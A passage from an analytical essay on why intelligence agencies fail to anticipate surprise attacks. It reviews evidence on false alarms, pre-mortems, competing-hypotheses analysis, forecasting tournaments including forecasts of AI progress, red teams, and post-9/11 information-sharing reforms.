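The example assumes that one report in 10,000 is real. An agency can estimate this proportion, called the base rate, from experience with familiar crimes, but nobody can estimate it for a kind of attack that has never happened. If the base rate were one in 100,000, a report that had passed two independent filters would have only about an 8% chance of being real. Given the volume of threat reports that Richard Clarke described before September 2001, the lower base rate may be more realistic.

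No one can know that a filter catches 95% of a new kind of threat, because there are no past cases to test it on. In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure* describes how American security staff X-rayed every inch of it and found nothing. The carving contained a cavity that Soviet operators flooded with microwaves from outside, and they listened to conversations in the ambassador's office for seven years. The staff could not recognise a kind of listening device they had not met before.

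### False-alarm fatigue

An agency can miss fewer real threats by loosening its filter, but the extra false alarms will make officials less willing to respond.

Israel's high command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October he failed to persuade his colleagues although he was right. This account is second-hand, as Betts learned it from the scholar Michael Handel in a private communication, but it shows how a false alarm can reduce one person's influence as well as make an institution less alert.

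An analyst can lose credibility in the same way when a correct warning leads the attacker to cancel.

Rewarding analysts for accuracy can make them reluctant to warn. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues came to him every year with predictions of war, and he denied them each time. He reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." His record would have been excellent by most standards, but he would have missed both world wars.

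Overall accuracy scores for intelligence agencies have a similar weakness. War on the Rocks reports that Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, reviewed the history of American analysis from 2003 and found that it was right about three-quarters of the time. This average is a poor guide to how well agencies anticipate surprise attacks, which are rare and account for much of the harm.

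Responding to every alarm is also expensive. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a Detroit-bound airliner. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, Betts said that Abdulmutallab looked like an obvious suspect in hindsight, but that the authorities had worrying fragments of information about many other people. Following up every such lead would require many more staff and waste much of their effort. Betts expected people to turn against the expense until the next disaster.

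Responding to a false alarm can still be the right decision. In the invented example, about one flagged report in 106 is real after the first filter, so a precaution that would fully prevent the damage is worth taking after every flagged report if it costs less than about one 106th of that damage. Changing a guard rota might pass this test, but closing an airport probably would not. Officials may tolerate false alarms more easily if they agree on low-cost responses beforehand and know how many alarms to expect.

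### Whether inevitability excuses failure

Betts's claim concerns the whole record of intelligence, so it cannot settle whether officials could have prevented a particular attack. Jervis likewise holds that individual failures may be avoidable even though failure in general is not. James Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that accurate signals always exist before a major failure and that failures will happen anyway. The first idea keeps scholars looking for ways to use those signals better.

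The 9/11 Commission's best reply to Betts is that the agencies rarely used their own warning methods against al Qaeda. They did apply these methods to the group's unconventional weapons, so the methods were neither lost nor too difficult to use. Betts could cite the 1992 recommendations on warning as another case of reforms that faded over time, but that would not show that later directors had to let them fade.

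Jervis, too, thinks that analysts could do better with ordinary methods from the social sciences. They could ask what evidence they would expect to see if they were right, and treat its absence as information. They could also compare cases where a supposed cause was present with cases where it was absent. He expects this to improve their chances of being right, but not to guarantee it.

The belief that failure is inevitable can also protect people who neglected their work, because an agency can appeal to it after every failure. *Intelligent Design*, an essay critical of intelligence reform, argues that Americans call for reforms partly because they want to blame bad events on a specific problem that someone can fix. This may be true, but officials could say the same about a badly needed reform.

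Fischhoff took a more useful position, writing that punishing people for errors in a fallible system is unfair and self-defeating unless someone also admits the fallibility and does "something to improve the system". An inquiry can therefore excuse officials for failing to predict an attack and still hold them responsible for weaknesses they knew about, such as the missing procedure that Clarke's 1998 exercise revealed.

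## Whether structured methods improve foresight

In 2004, the 9/11 Commission asked for a way to make imagination routine, and Congress passed a law requiring American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures, such as listing rival hypotheses, meant to reduce errors of judgement. Britain and other Western countries made similar changes. Most agencies adopted the techniques because they looked sensible, and researchers have since tested only a few properly.

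The Commission's proposal still has supporters. In the HSToday article *Have We Conquered the Failure of Imagination?*, Robin Champ calls for agencies to set up "dedicated foresight cells" and use scenarios more widely. Champ, a former head of strategy at the US Secret Service who now works for a strategy consultancy, cites the attacks of 2001 and 2023 as reasons to adopt these methods but offers no evidence that they improve foresight.

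A method could improve foresight by identifying dangers that nobody had considered, estimating the likelihood of dangers more accurately, or getting someone to act on them. A method that does one of these well may do another badly. The FAA's analysts had already thought of suicide hijacking in 1999, so they needed a better estimate of how likely it was rather than a session to generate ideas.

### The pre-mortem

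The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a 2007 article, is a way of finding flaws in a plan before anyone carries it out. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, the members write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. The leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

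Because participants first work alone, nobody has to speak against a confident colleague to get an idea onto the list. Announcing the failure as a fact also makes criticism part of the task. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for air campaign planners. During the pre-mortem, a previously silent member pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

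In *The premortem*, Collins traces the best-known claim about premortems to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good, but Klein's article described the result as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly.

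Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the whole pre-mortem procedure on 178 university students, who each used one of five approaches to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. They also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. The experiment shows that a pre-mortem can lower people's confidence in a plan, but not that their new level of confidence was more accurate.

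A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring foresight. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility.

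The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams had found serious risks that the original planners had missed, and the pre-mortem teams did better at this too. This is the best evidence that the method helps people anticipate surprises, although the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, all working on the same problem.

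People who use pre-mortems also report good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed the method. But the review covered almost eight years of a practice the site had already adopted, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned teams.

The main limitation of a pre-mortem for intelligence agencies is that it starts with a plan. A team can explain an imagined failure of its own project because it knows how the project is supposed to work, but an analyst trying to imagine an enemy's attack has no such plan. The method may therefore be more useful for testing defences, such as Israel's arrangements for calling up reserves, than for working out what an enemy will do.

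### Scenarios and inflated probabilities

In scenario planning, a group writes several accounts of how the future might develop. The accounts are meant to expose assumptions that everyone has been making, not to predict what will happen. Champ also recommends futures wheels, which are diagrams of the consequences of a change and the further consequences that follow from them. She also suggests threatcasting, in which participants imagine what could go wrong over the next ten years and work backwards to find ways of preventing it.

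These exercises make people consider possibilities they would otherwise ignore, which is what Schelling thought planners needed. But people tend to judge an event more likely after imagining or explaining how it could happen. A detailed story feels plausible because each step leads naturally to the next, even though every added detail makes the whole story less likely.

The effect grows when people divide one possibility into several, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described asking specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Their probabilities for different outcomes rose to a total of more than one, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The specialists most open to different ideas were affected most.

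People can overestimate the risk of terrorism when they consider possible attackers separately. In two experiments, the psychologist David Mandel asked undergraduates to estimate the probability of a terrorist attack. Their estimates for an attack by al Qaeda and an attack by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for any terrorist attack. An agency that writes a separate scenario for each method of attack could easily become more alarmed without learning anything new about its enemies.

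Writing a scenario makes remote dangers as well as real ones seem more probable, and the effect may be largest for the danger with the most vivid story. Some increase might be welcome if officials had been underestimating unfamiliar dangers. Still, it seems sensible to use scenarios to list possible dangers and then estimate the probabilities separately, checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%.

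### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is among the best-known structured techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Israeli analysts showed this bias in 1973.

The analyst lists all the possible explanations across the top of a table and all the relevant evidence down the side. Taking one row at a time, the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, then removes evidence that fits them all equally well. The analyst judges the explanation with the least evidence against it to be the most likely, then checks whether that conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and chooses indicators to watch for.

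ACH does not count evidence in favour of an explanation towards its score, so it can rank a poorly supported explanation first. Suppose that four reports strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. A rival explanation has almost nothing in its favour, but only one report mildly contradicts it. ACH ranks the rival first. Heuer's rule reflects the idea that scientists test a theory by trying to disprove it, but in intelligence work a single report can rarely disprove an explanation, because the report may be wrong.

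#### The experiment with British analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day of training in the technique and use it. The other half worked without it and were trained afterwards.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Treating the facts as independent, the researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a starting probability with new evidence.

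| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability after considering the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing each tribe's final probability by its starting share, or base rate, shows how well the evidence fits that tribe. The result is about 1.6 for the Acanda and 1.5 for the Conda, so the man's characteristics fitted the two about equally well. He was much more likely to be a Conda because there were six times as many of them, and ACH has no step for taking base rates into account.

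Dhami and colleagues then examined the analysts' written work.

| What the analysts did | Using ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was most useful for telling the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
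| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The technique made the analysts more thorough in some ways, but no better at finding the answer. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Most also counted the supporting evidence, which was probably wise. Only one rated the evidence consistently throughout. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, while every untrained analyst whose work could be checked reached one that did.

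The experiment also casts doubt on whether analysts have the problem that ACH is supposed to solve. Only four of the untrained analysts relied entirely on supporting evidence. Most weighed evidence on both sides without being told to.

In a questionnaire after the task, the analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% for the untrained group and 177% for the group that used ACH. The ACH group's probabilities were also slightly further from the correct ones, though both differences could have been due to chance. The ACH group was much better at rating which facts were useful, but the members who did this best were no more accurate than the others.

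A simple calculation helped far more than the technique. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. This second gain is less impressive because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, but only averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes more accurately.

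Real intelligence problems are messier than this one, and analysts do not receive a table of exact percentages. Supporters of ACH could reasonably say that the technique is meant for problems where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody can calculate the answer. Dhami and colleagues saw no reason why it should do better on harder problems after failing on an easy one. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

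#### Other experiments

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study of 24 people by Lehner and Adelman, reports the most favourable result. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias among participants with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, partly because the experienced group showed less bias to begin with. The technique did not make people more willing to switch from one explanation to another.

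The intelligence scholar Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government taught its analysts, using a scenario based on a real case about Iraq's weapons. As *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* notes, she found in 2019 that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the tendency to give too much weight to information because of when it arrived. Her sample was small, so she could have missed a modest benefit. The larger experiment in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, with 227 participants and uncertain evidence, found that people who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique.

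Researchers have also tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 191 law students, who judged whether a suspect was guilty. Students in both the ACH and comparison groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little bias to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

Together, these results give agencies little reason to make ACH compulsory. It may still be useful as a record, because a supervisor can see from the table which explanations an analyst considered. But a tidy table could make a conclusion look more reliable than it is, especially if the analyst reached it in some other way.

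### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament tests probability estimates against real events. Participants answer questions that have a clear deadline, such as whether a named leader will lose office by the end of the year, and they can update their answers as news arrives. Organisers usually score them with the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, its simplest form is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

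where N is the number of questions, f is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are costly.

From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. By Tetlock's account, it was so far ahead after two years that the sponsor dropped the other university teams. The project trained some volunteers, put some into teams and grouped its best performers together as "superforecasters". It also combined individual forecasts mathematically, giving more weight to people with good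 records.

*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years, compared with an untrained control group. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The training took less than an hour and taught people to avoid common errors in estimating probabilities. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

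The gain is modest, but the evidence for it is much stronger than for ACH, because the forecasters were predicting real events and the improvement appeared year after year. Forecasters also learn from their scores how wrong they have been, which analysts who use words such as "possible" and "likely" may never find out.

#### Why good scores say little about rare disasters

Forecasting tournaments work best for questions someone has thought to ask. Before September 2001, a forecaster could have given a useful warning of suicide hijackings only if someone had asked about them. Organisers also prefer questions they can settle within a year or two, with outcomes that are neither certain nor extremely unlikely.

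The Brier score is also a poor test of forecasts about rare disasters. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 0% can expect an average score of 0.001, and one who always gives the correct 0.1% can expect 0.000999, which is only one millionth better. A lifetime of scores would not be enough to tell the two apart. A forecaster who always says 10% would score about ten times worse than either, though a government might prefer overestimating the risk to ignoring it.

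A good record on ordinary questions may be a reason to trust someone's judgement about rare events, but this is an assumption, and it is weakest for unprecedented dangers, which have no known base rate.

#### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to extend these methods to larger dangers. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other threats, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. Many questions concerned events decades away, but some had much earlier deadlines, so the institute could check those answers.

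The superforecasters put the average chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so this result alone does not prove that the forecasters were careless. But they also underestimated progress on the institute's other questions about AI tests. Across four such questions, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. Faster progress in AI would affect all four questions, so the forecasters may have made one large error rather than four separate ones.

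The superforecasters made this error despite their skill, and they did worse than the experts on these questions. This may be because superforecasters often start from how things have usually gone, which works well when the world changes slowly but poorly when progress is speeding up. Across all the questions the institute could score by then, the two groups were about equally accurate.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, compared a newer panel's forecasts with recent test results. It concluded that the median expert was probably still underestimating progress by a substantial amount, even after the Olympiad result. A tournament can therefore reveal a systematic mistake without preventing forecasters from repeating it. Still, the written probabilities made the mistake measurable, and a government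 could use that knowledge to prepare for faster change than the experts expect.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred view. The idea is attractive because groups that agree too easily may overlook other possibilities, and people who hold an unpopular view may not want to express it. Betts objected that the argument for the other side might be wrong. Another weakness is that everyone knows the advocate is acting.

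In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment she ran in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been prepared by the researchers. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third also agreed in some groups but argued for a high award in others.

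Some participants were told that the dissenter sincerely believed in the high award, and others that the dissenter was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many repeated what someone else had said. People who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent made people more likely to consider other views.

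In a second experiment, Nemeth measured the number and quality of groups' solutions. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of devil's advocacy she tried, including one in which the advocate believed the position they argued. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she suggested that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

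These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they predicted events correctly, and their participants were not intelligence analysts. Appointed critics may also have some advantages over other formal methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which members debate two plans based on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

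An agency can find people who sincerely disagree and make sure that senior officials hear them, but it cannot order its staff to disagree sincerely. Before Midway, Nimitz could choose between two sincere, opposing assessments. Israeli military intelligence also had a sincere dissenter, Sergeant V, but sincerity did not help because superiors were free to dismiss a junior analyst's warning.

### Standing red teams

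Some agencies keep a permanent group to challenge their assumptions, so they don't have to appoint a critic for each question. George Tenet created the CIA's Red Cell within days of the September 11 attacks. He wanted a small group to write short, deliberately speculative papers from unfamiliar points of view, including al Qaeda's. In a February 2010 paper, which WikiLeaks later published, the Red Cell considered what might happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

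The Red Cell is probably the closest thing American intelligence has to the routine exercise of imagination that the 9/11 Commission wanted. Since most of its papers are secret, outsiders cannot compare its useful ideas with its false alarms. Having such a unit did not ensure that someone would challenge the most important judgements. The agencies completed their estimate of Iraq's weapons a year after Tenet created the Red Cell, and Jervis found that no red team had attacked the prevailing view.

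Israeli military intelligence set up an internal review unit after 1973 to act as devil's advocate. Its officers read the same intelligence as the main research departments, write papers that argue for different conclusions and can send them directly to senior decision-makers. This direct access gives them an advantage over someone like Sergeant V, who had to persuade a chain of superiors.

The arrangement did not overturn the army's belief that Hamas was deterred, which the red teams of September 2023 largely shared. A reviewer who has read the same reports and worked in the same organisation for years may share its beliefs. An institution could choose outside reviewers or give reviewers different sources, but outsiders might find it harder to get access to secrets and to be taken seriously.

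Judging either institution only by its failures would be unfair. A unit whose job is to argue against the usual view will be wrong most of the time if the usual view is mostly right. A better test would be to record each challenge when the unit makes it, then see whether it led anyone to collect new intelligence or change a plan, and whether that proved useful.

### Getting people to act on the results

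Most experiments on structured methods end when participants hand in their answers. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports what participants did afterwards. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, held pre-mortems early in year-long projects to build computer games. On average, each team thought of 17.8 different reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them.

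Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complicated, with too many levels or branching stories. Few teams took the obvious step of simplifying their designs, even though they had identified the problem themselves and had nobody else to persuade and no secrets to protect. An intelligence analyst who finds a weakness usually has to convince another organisation to spend money on fixing it.

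The teams may have had good reasons to keep their designs, and ten groups of game developers are a small sample. But something similar happened in Richard Clarke's 1998 hijacked-jet exercise, which showed officials a specific problem they could have fixed fairly cheaply but did not lead them to a solution.

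## Whether wider information sharing has prevented attacks

In its largest reforms after the September 2001 attacks, the American government tried to remove the barriers that had kept the hijackers' names and the flight-school reports in separate offices. Congress made the main changes in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. In 2009, a man American officials already suspected of involvement with extremists boarded an airliner to Detroit with a bomb.

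### How the reforms were meant to work

The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies. Previously, the head of the CIA had also done this job. The new director had more influence over budgets and common rules, but most of the agencies stayed in their departments.

The act also made the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) the main organisation for analysing the government's intelligence on terrorism. It has access to every intelligence database and to law enforcement information, and keeps the central record of known and suspected terrorists. If it had existed in 2001, its analysts could in principle have read the CIA's cable about Nawaf al-Hazmi and the FBI's Phoenix memo without asking either agency's permission.

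A third part of the act dealt with organisations outside the intelligence agencies, such as local police and private companies. It required the president to set up an Information Sharing Environment, a framework of rules and technical standards rather than a single database. According to *Counterterrorism* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), a programme manager was supposed to run the framework, settle disputes over sharing and report on progress.

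States and large cities run fusion centres, where staff from different agencies collect and analyse reports of threats. The centres pass federal warnings to local police and local observations to federal agencies. For example, if a police officer reports someone behaving oddly near a dam, an analyst compares the behaviour with a list of criteria, then decides whether the circumstances suggest preparation for terrorism. If they do, the centre can send federal agencies a suspicious activity report.

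### The Christmas Day plot of 2009

Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 descended towards Detroit. Senators Feinstein and Bond, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the attack failed only because the bomb didn't explode.

Abdulmutallab's father had already reported his concerns to American officials in Nigeria. Embassy staff recommended putting the son on the No Fly List because they suspected "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists". Officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided they had enough evidence to enter him in the general terrorism database, but not enough to put him on a watchlist.

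The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 points of failure, only some of which involved information that did not reach someone.

| Problem | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reports did not reach people | The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack, and a wrongly configured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from seeing others |
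| Searches were too narrow | A consular officer did not find Abdulmutallab's US visa, and a CIA office's limited name search missed the key reports on him |
| Rules discouraged action | Officials read the watchlisting standard rigidly, and the NSA did not nominate people it had only partly identified |
| Nobody followed up | The NCTC's watchlisting office processed the information it received but did no further research |
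| Attention was elsewhere | Analysts concentrated on what al Qaeda's branch in Yemen might do there, not in the United States |

Officials disagreed about whether this was a failure to share. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the agencies had shared the intelligence but failed to connect and understand it. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, both on the committee, rejected this distinction because the review had found some of the same faults as the inquiries into the September 2001 attacks. Feinstein and Bond also said that some CIA material and intercepted communications never reached the right places.

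Blair had the better explanation of the central failure. The CIA and the NCTC both had access to all the relevant reporting, so either could have connected it. Circulating the CIA report more widely would have given other analysts a chance to notice the danger, but the two agencies best placed to notice it had already missed it.

The committee also found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The NCTC told the senators that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting the information. Its daily threat reports covered only the most serious cases, and no single office there examined the rest. The reforms had given the NCTC access to the kind of information that nobody had combined in 2001, but they had not made anyone responsible for following every case.

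Betts pointed out that the case looked clearer in hindsight, and intelligence officials told the committee that other threats had seemed more urgent at the time. This is a reasonable defence of the analysts who did not see a plot in the reports, but it does not excuse the faulty computer profile or the failure to assign responsibility.

### The 2012 review of fusion centres

A Senate subcommittee examined whether fusion centres were sending useful information to the federal government. The subcommittee's investigators reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports from a one-year period, according to Security Magazine. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of the drafts, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked violating rules that protect civil liberties. The investigators could not identify any report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped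 to disrupt an active plot.

Homeland Security officials could not say exactly how much the centres had cost. Government estimates of federal spending ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, and states and cities had contributed more.

The department replied that the review was outdated and inaccurate and ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee also defended the centres, stating that they had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases" (quoted in Dansky, 2012, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union).

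The department was right that counting written reports leaves out telephone calls, training and help with local investigations. But the centres were supposed to give federal agencies information they would otherwise lack, and the review tested directly whether they did. A "significant role" could also mean anything from supplying the first lead to checking an address after the FBI had opened a case.

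### What the auditors measured

GAO put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and removed it in February 2017, citing significant progress in how agencies shared intelligence. This was the most favourable official assessment of the reforms, but it concerned the programme's management more than its results.

*Terrorism-Related Information Sharing*, a GAO summary, lists nine actions that led to the removal. They included giving the programme's leaders enough authority, identifying costs and agreeing on a plan. Another was to show that the government had, or was developing, measures of whether sharing had improved. None of the nine required evidence that sharing had stopped an attack. GAO also warned that some risk remained.

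The programme manager resigned later that year, and the president did not name a successor. By then, agencies had completed 13 of the 16 objectives in their 2013 plan. They still had to label data consistently, create a common way of checking who may see it, and agree on rules for finding and retrieving information across federal systems. These gaps had mattered in 2009, when some analysts had to search several databases separately for information on Abdulmutallab.

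Agencies ran further projects after 2017, but GAO found in 2023 that nobody had assessed how far these had advanced the remaining objectives. A 2020 law made it harder to fill the vacant post of programme manager, because it barred the president from delegating responsibility for the framework to the Director of National Intelligence but left the director responsible for appointing the manager. The director's office delayed GAO's audit by about six months while it checked the text for sensitive information.

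The coordinating bodies have also faced staff cuts. In July 2025, after police groups objected, the Department of Homeland Security paused a plan to cut its intelligence office, which works with fusion centres, from about 1,000 people to 275. The following month, Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%.

These announcements do not show whether agencies now share less. A smaller organisation might have clearer responsibilities, but the NCTC's analysis directorate was already short of staff before the 2009 plot. Chambliss and Burr thought overlapping analysis was useful because one agency could catch what another had missed, as long as one agency had final responsibility.

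### Plots that shared information helped to stop

The clearest success came ten months after the Detroit attempt. In October 2010, al Qaeda's branch in Yemen hid explosives in two printers and sent them as air freight addressed to Chicago. Saudi intelligence warned other governments and supplied the parcels' tracking numbers. Authorities in Dubai found one of the bombs. British police had searched the other parcel at East Midlands Airport and found nothing, but they examined it again after the discovery in Dubai and found the second bomb.

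Sharing was essential here because the Saudis had the information but not the parcels. The British search improved once officials knew what their counterparts in Dubai had found. But the warning came from a foreign ally, so the case is little evidence of whether sharing through the NCTC or fusion centres has prevented attacks.

The CIA has also claimed success in stopping a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna in 2024. It credited a law that allows American officials to collect foreigners' calls and messages, according to *US intel officials scramble to keep surveillance law running amid Iran war* (Grayer, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026). Austrian authorities made the arrests, so information from the United States could have stopped the attack only if it reached them. But the CIA was promoting this success while the administration was asking Congress to renew the law, which mainly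 concerns collecting information rather than sharing it.

In both cases, someone had a specific lead and could tell who needed it. The same was true of the Fort Dix plot, in which local police passed the shop's video to the FBI. Before the Detroit attempt, by contrast, an analyst needed to notice that several partial reports referred to the same person. Wider access makes this possible, but the analyst still needs time and a reason to look.

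### The costs of sharing

#### Overload

Several analysts told the Senate committee that they could not link the reports on Abdulmutallab because they struggled to search so much material alongside their daily work. In the earlier invented example, giving the agency another 10,000 harmless reports would produce about 100 more false alarms.

Better search tools would help, and the committee recommended technology that could find connections between reports and rank threats. It also wanted analysts to have wider access to counterterrorism intelligence. A separate review panel led by John McLaughlin, the former deputy director of the CIA, opposed one of the committee's recommendations for expanding access, but the committee's public summary does not give the panel's reasons.

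#### Privacy

Wider sharing can spread information about people who have done nothing wrong. One fusion centre wrote a report on a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Others reported on American citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. Such reports can put innocent people under suspicion in several agencies at once, and they add to the irrelevant material that analysts must search through.

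#### Leaks

Sharing also increases the damage one person can do. In 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied from classified networks. The State Department had made its cables available on a military network so that other agencies could use them. After the leak, it temporarily cut off that access.

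In 2023, investigators traced another leak to Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted classified documents in online chat groups. He worked in technical support, and his job did not require him to read intelligence about the war in Ukraine. Colleagues had noticed him looking at classified material but had not reported everything they knew.

Both leaks justify controlling access more carefully, but not returning to the arrangements of 2001. Agencies can let analysts search across organisations while recording what each person opens and limiting bulk copying. This is difficult without a common system for checking identity and access, which was still unfinished in 2017. Poor security can also reduce sharing, because an agency that expects leaks will be reluctant to open its files.

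### Protecting companies that share cyber threats

Many warnings of cyber attacks first reach private companies, which may fear lawsuits if they pass them on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses this fear for companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack or the measures that defenders use against it.

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act protects companies from certain lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and disclosing threat information. It also lets competitors exchange this information without breaking antitrust law. Companies keep their trade secrets and legal privilege in what they share. The shared information is exempt from freedom of information requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

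The act expired at the end of September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress restored it on 12 November, until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date.

In September 2026, Congress extended the act again as part of a temporary funding bill. DiMolfetta reported on 2 November that the protections were in force until 11 December (*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). By early November, the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend them through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*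 (2026).

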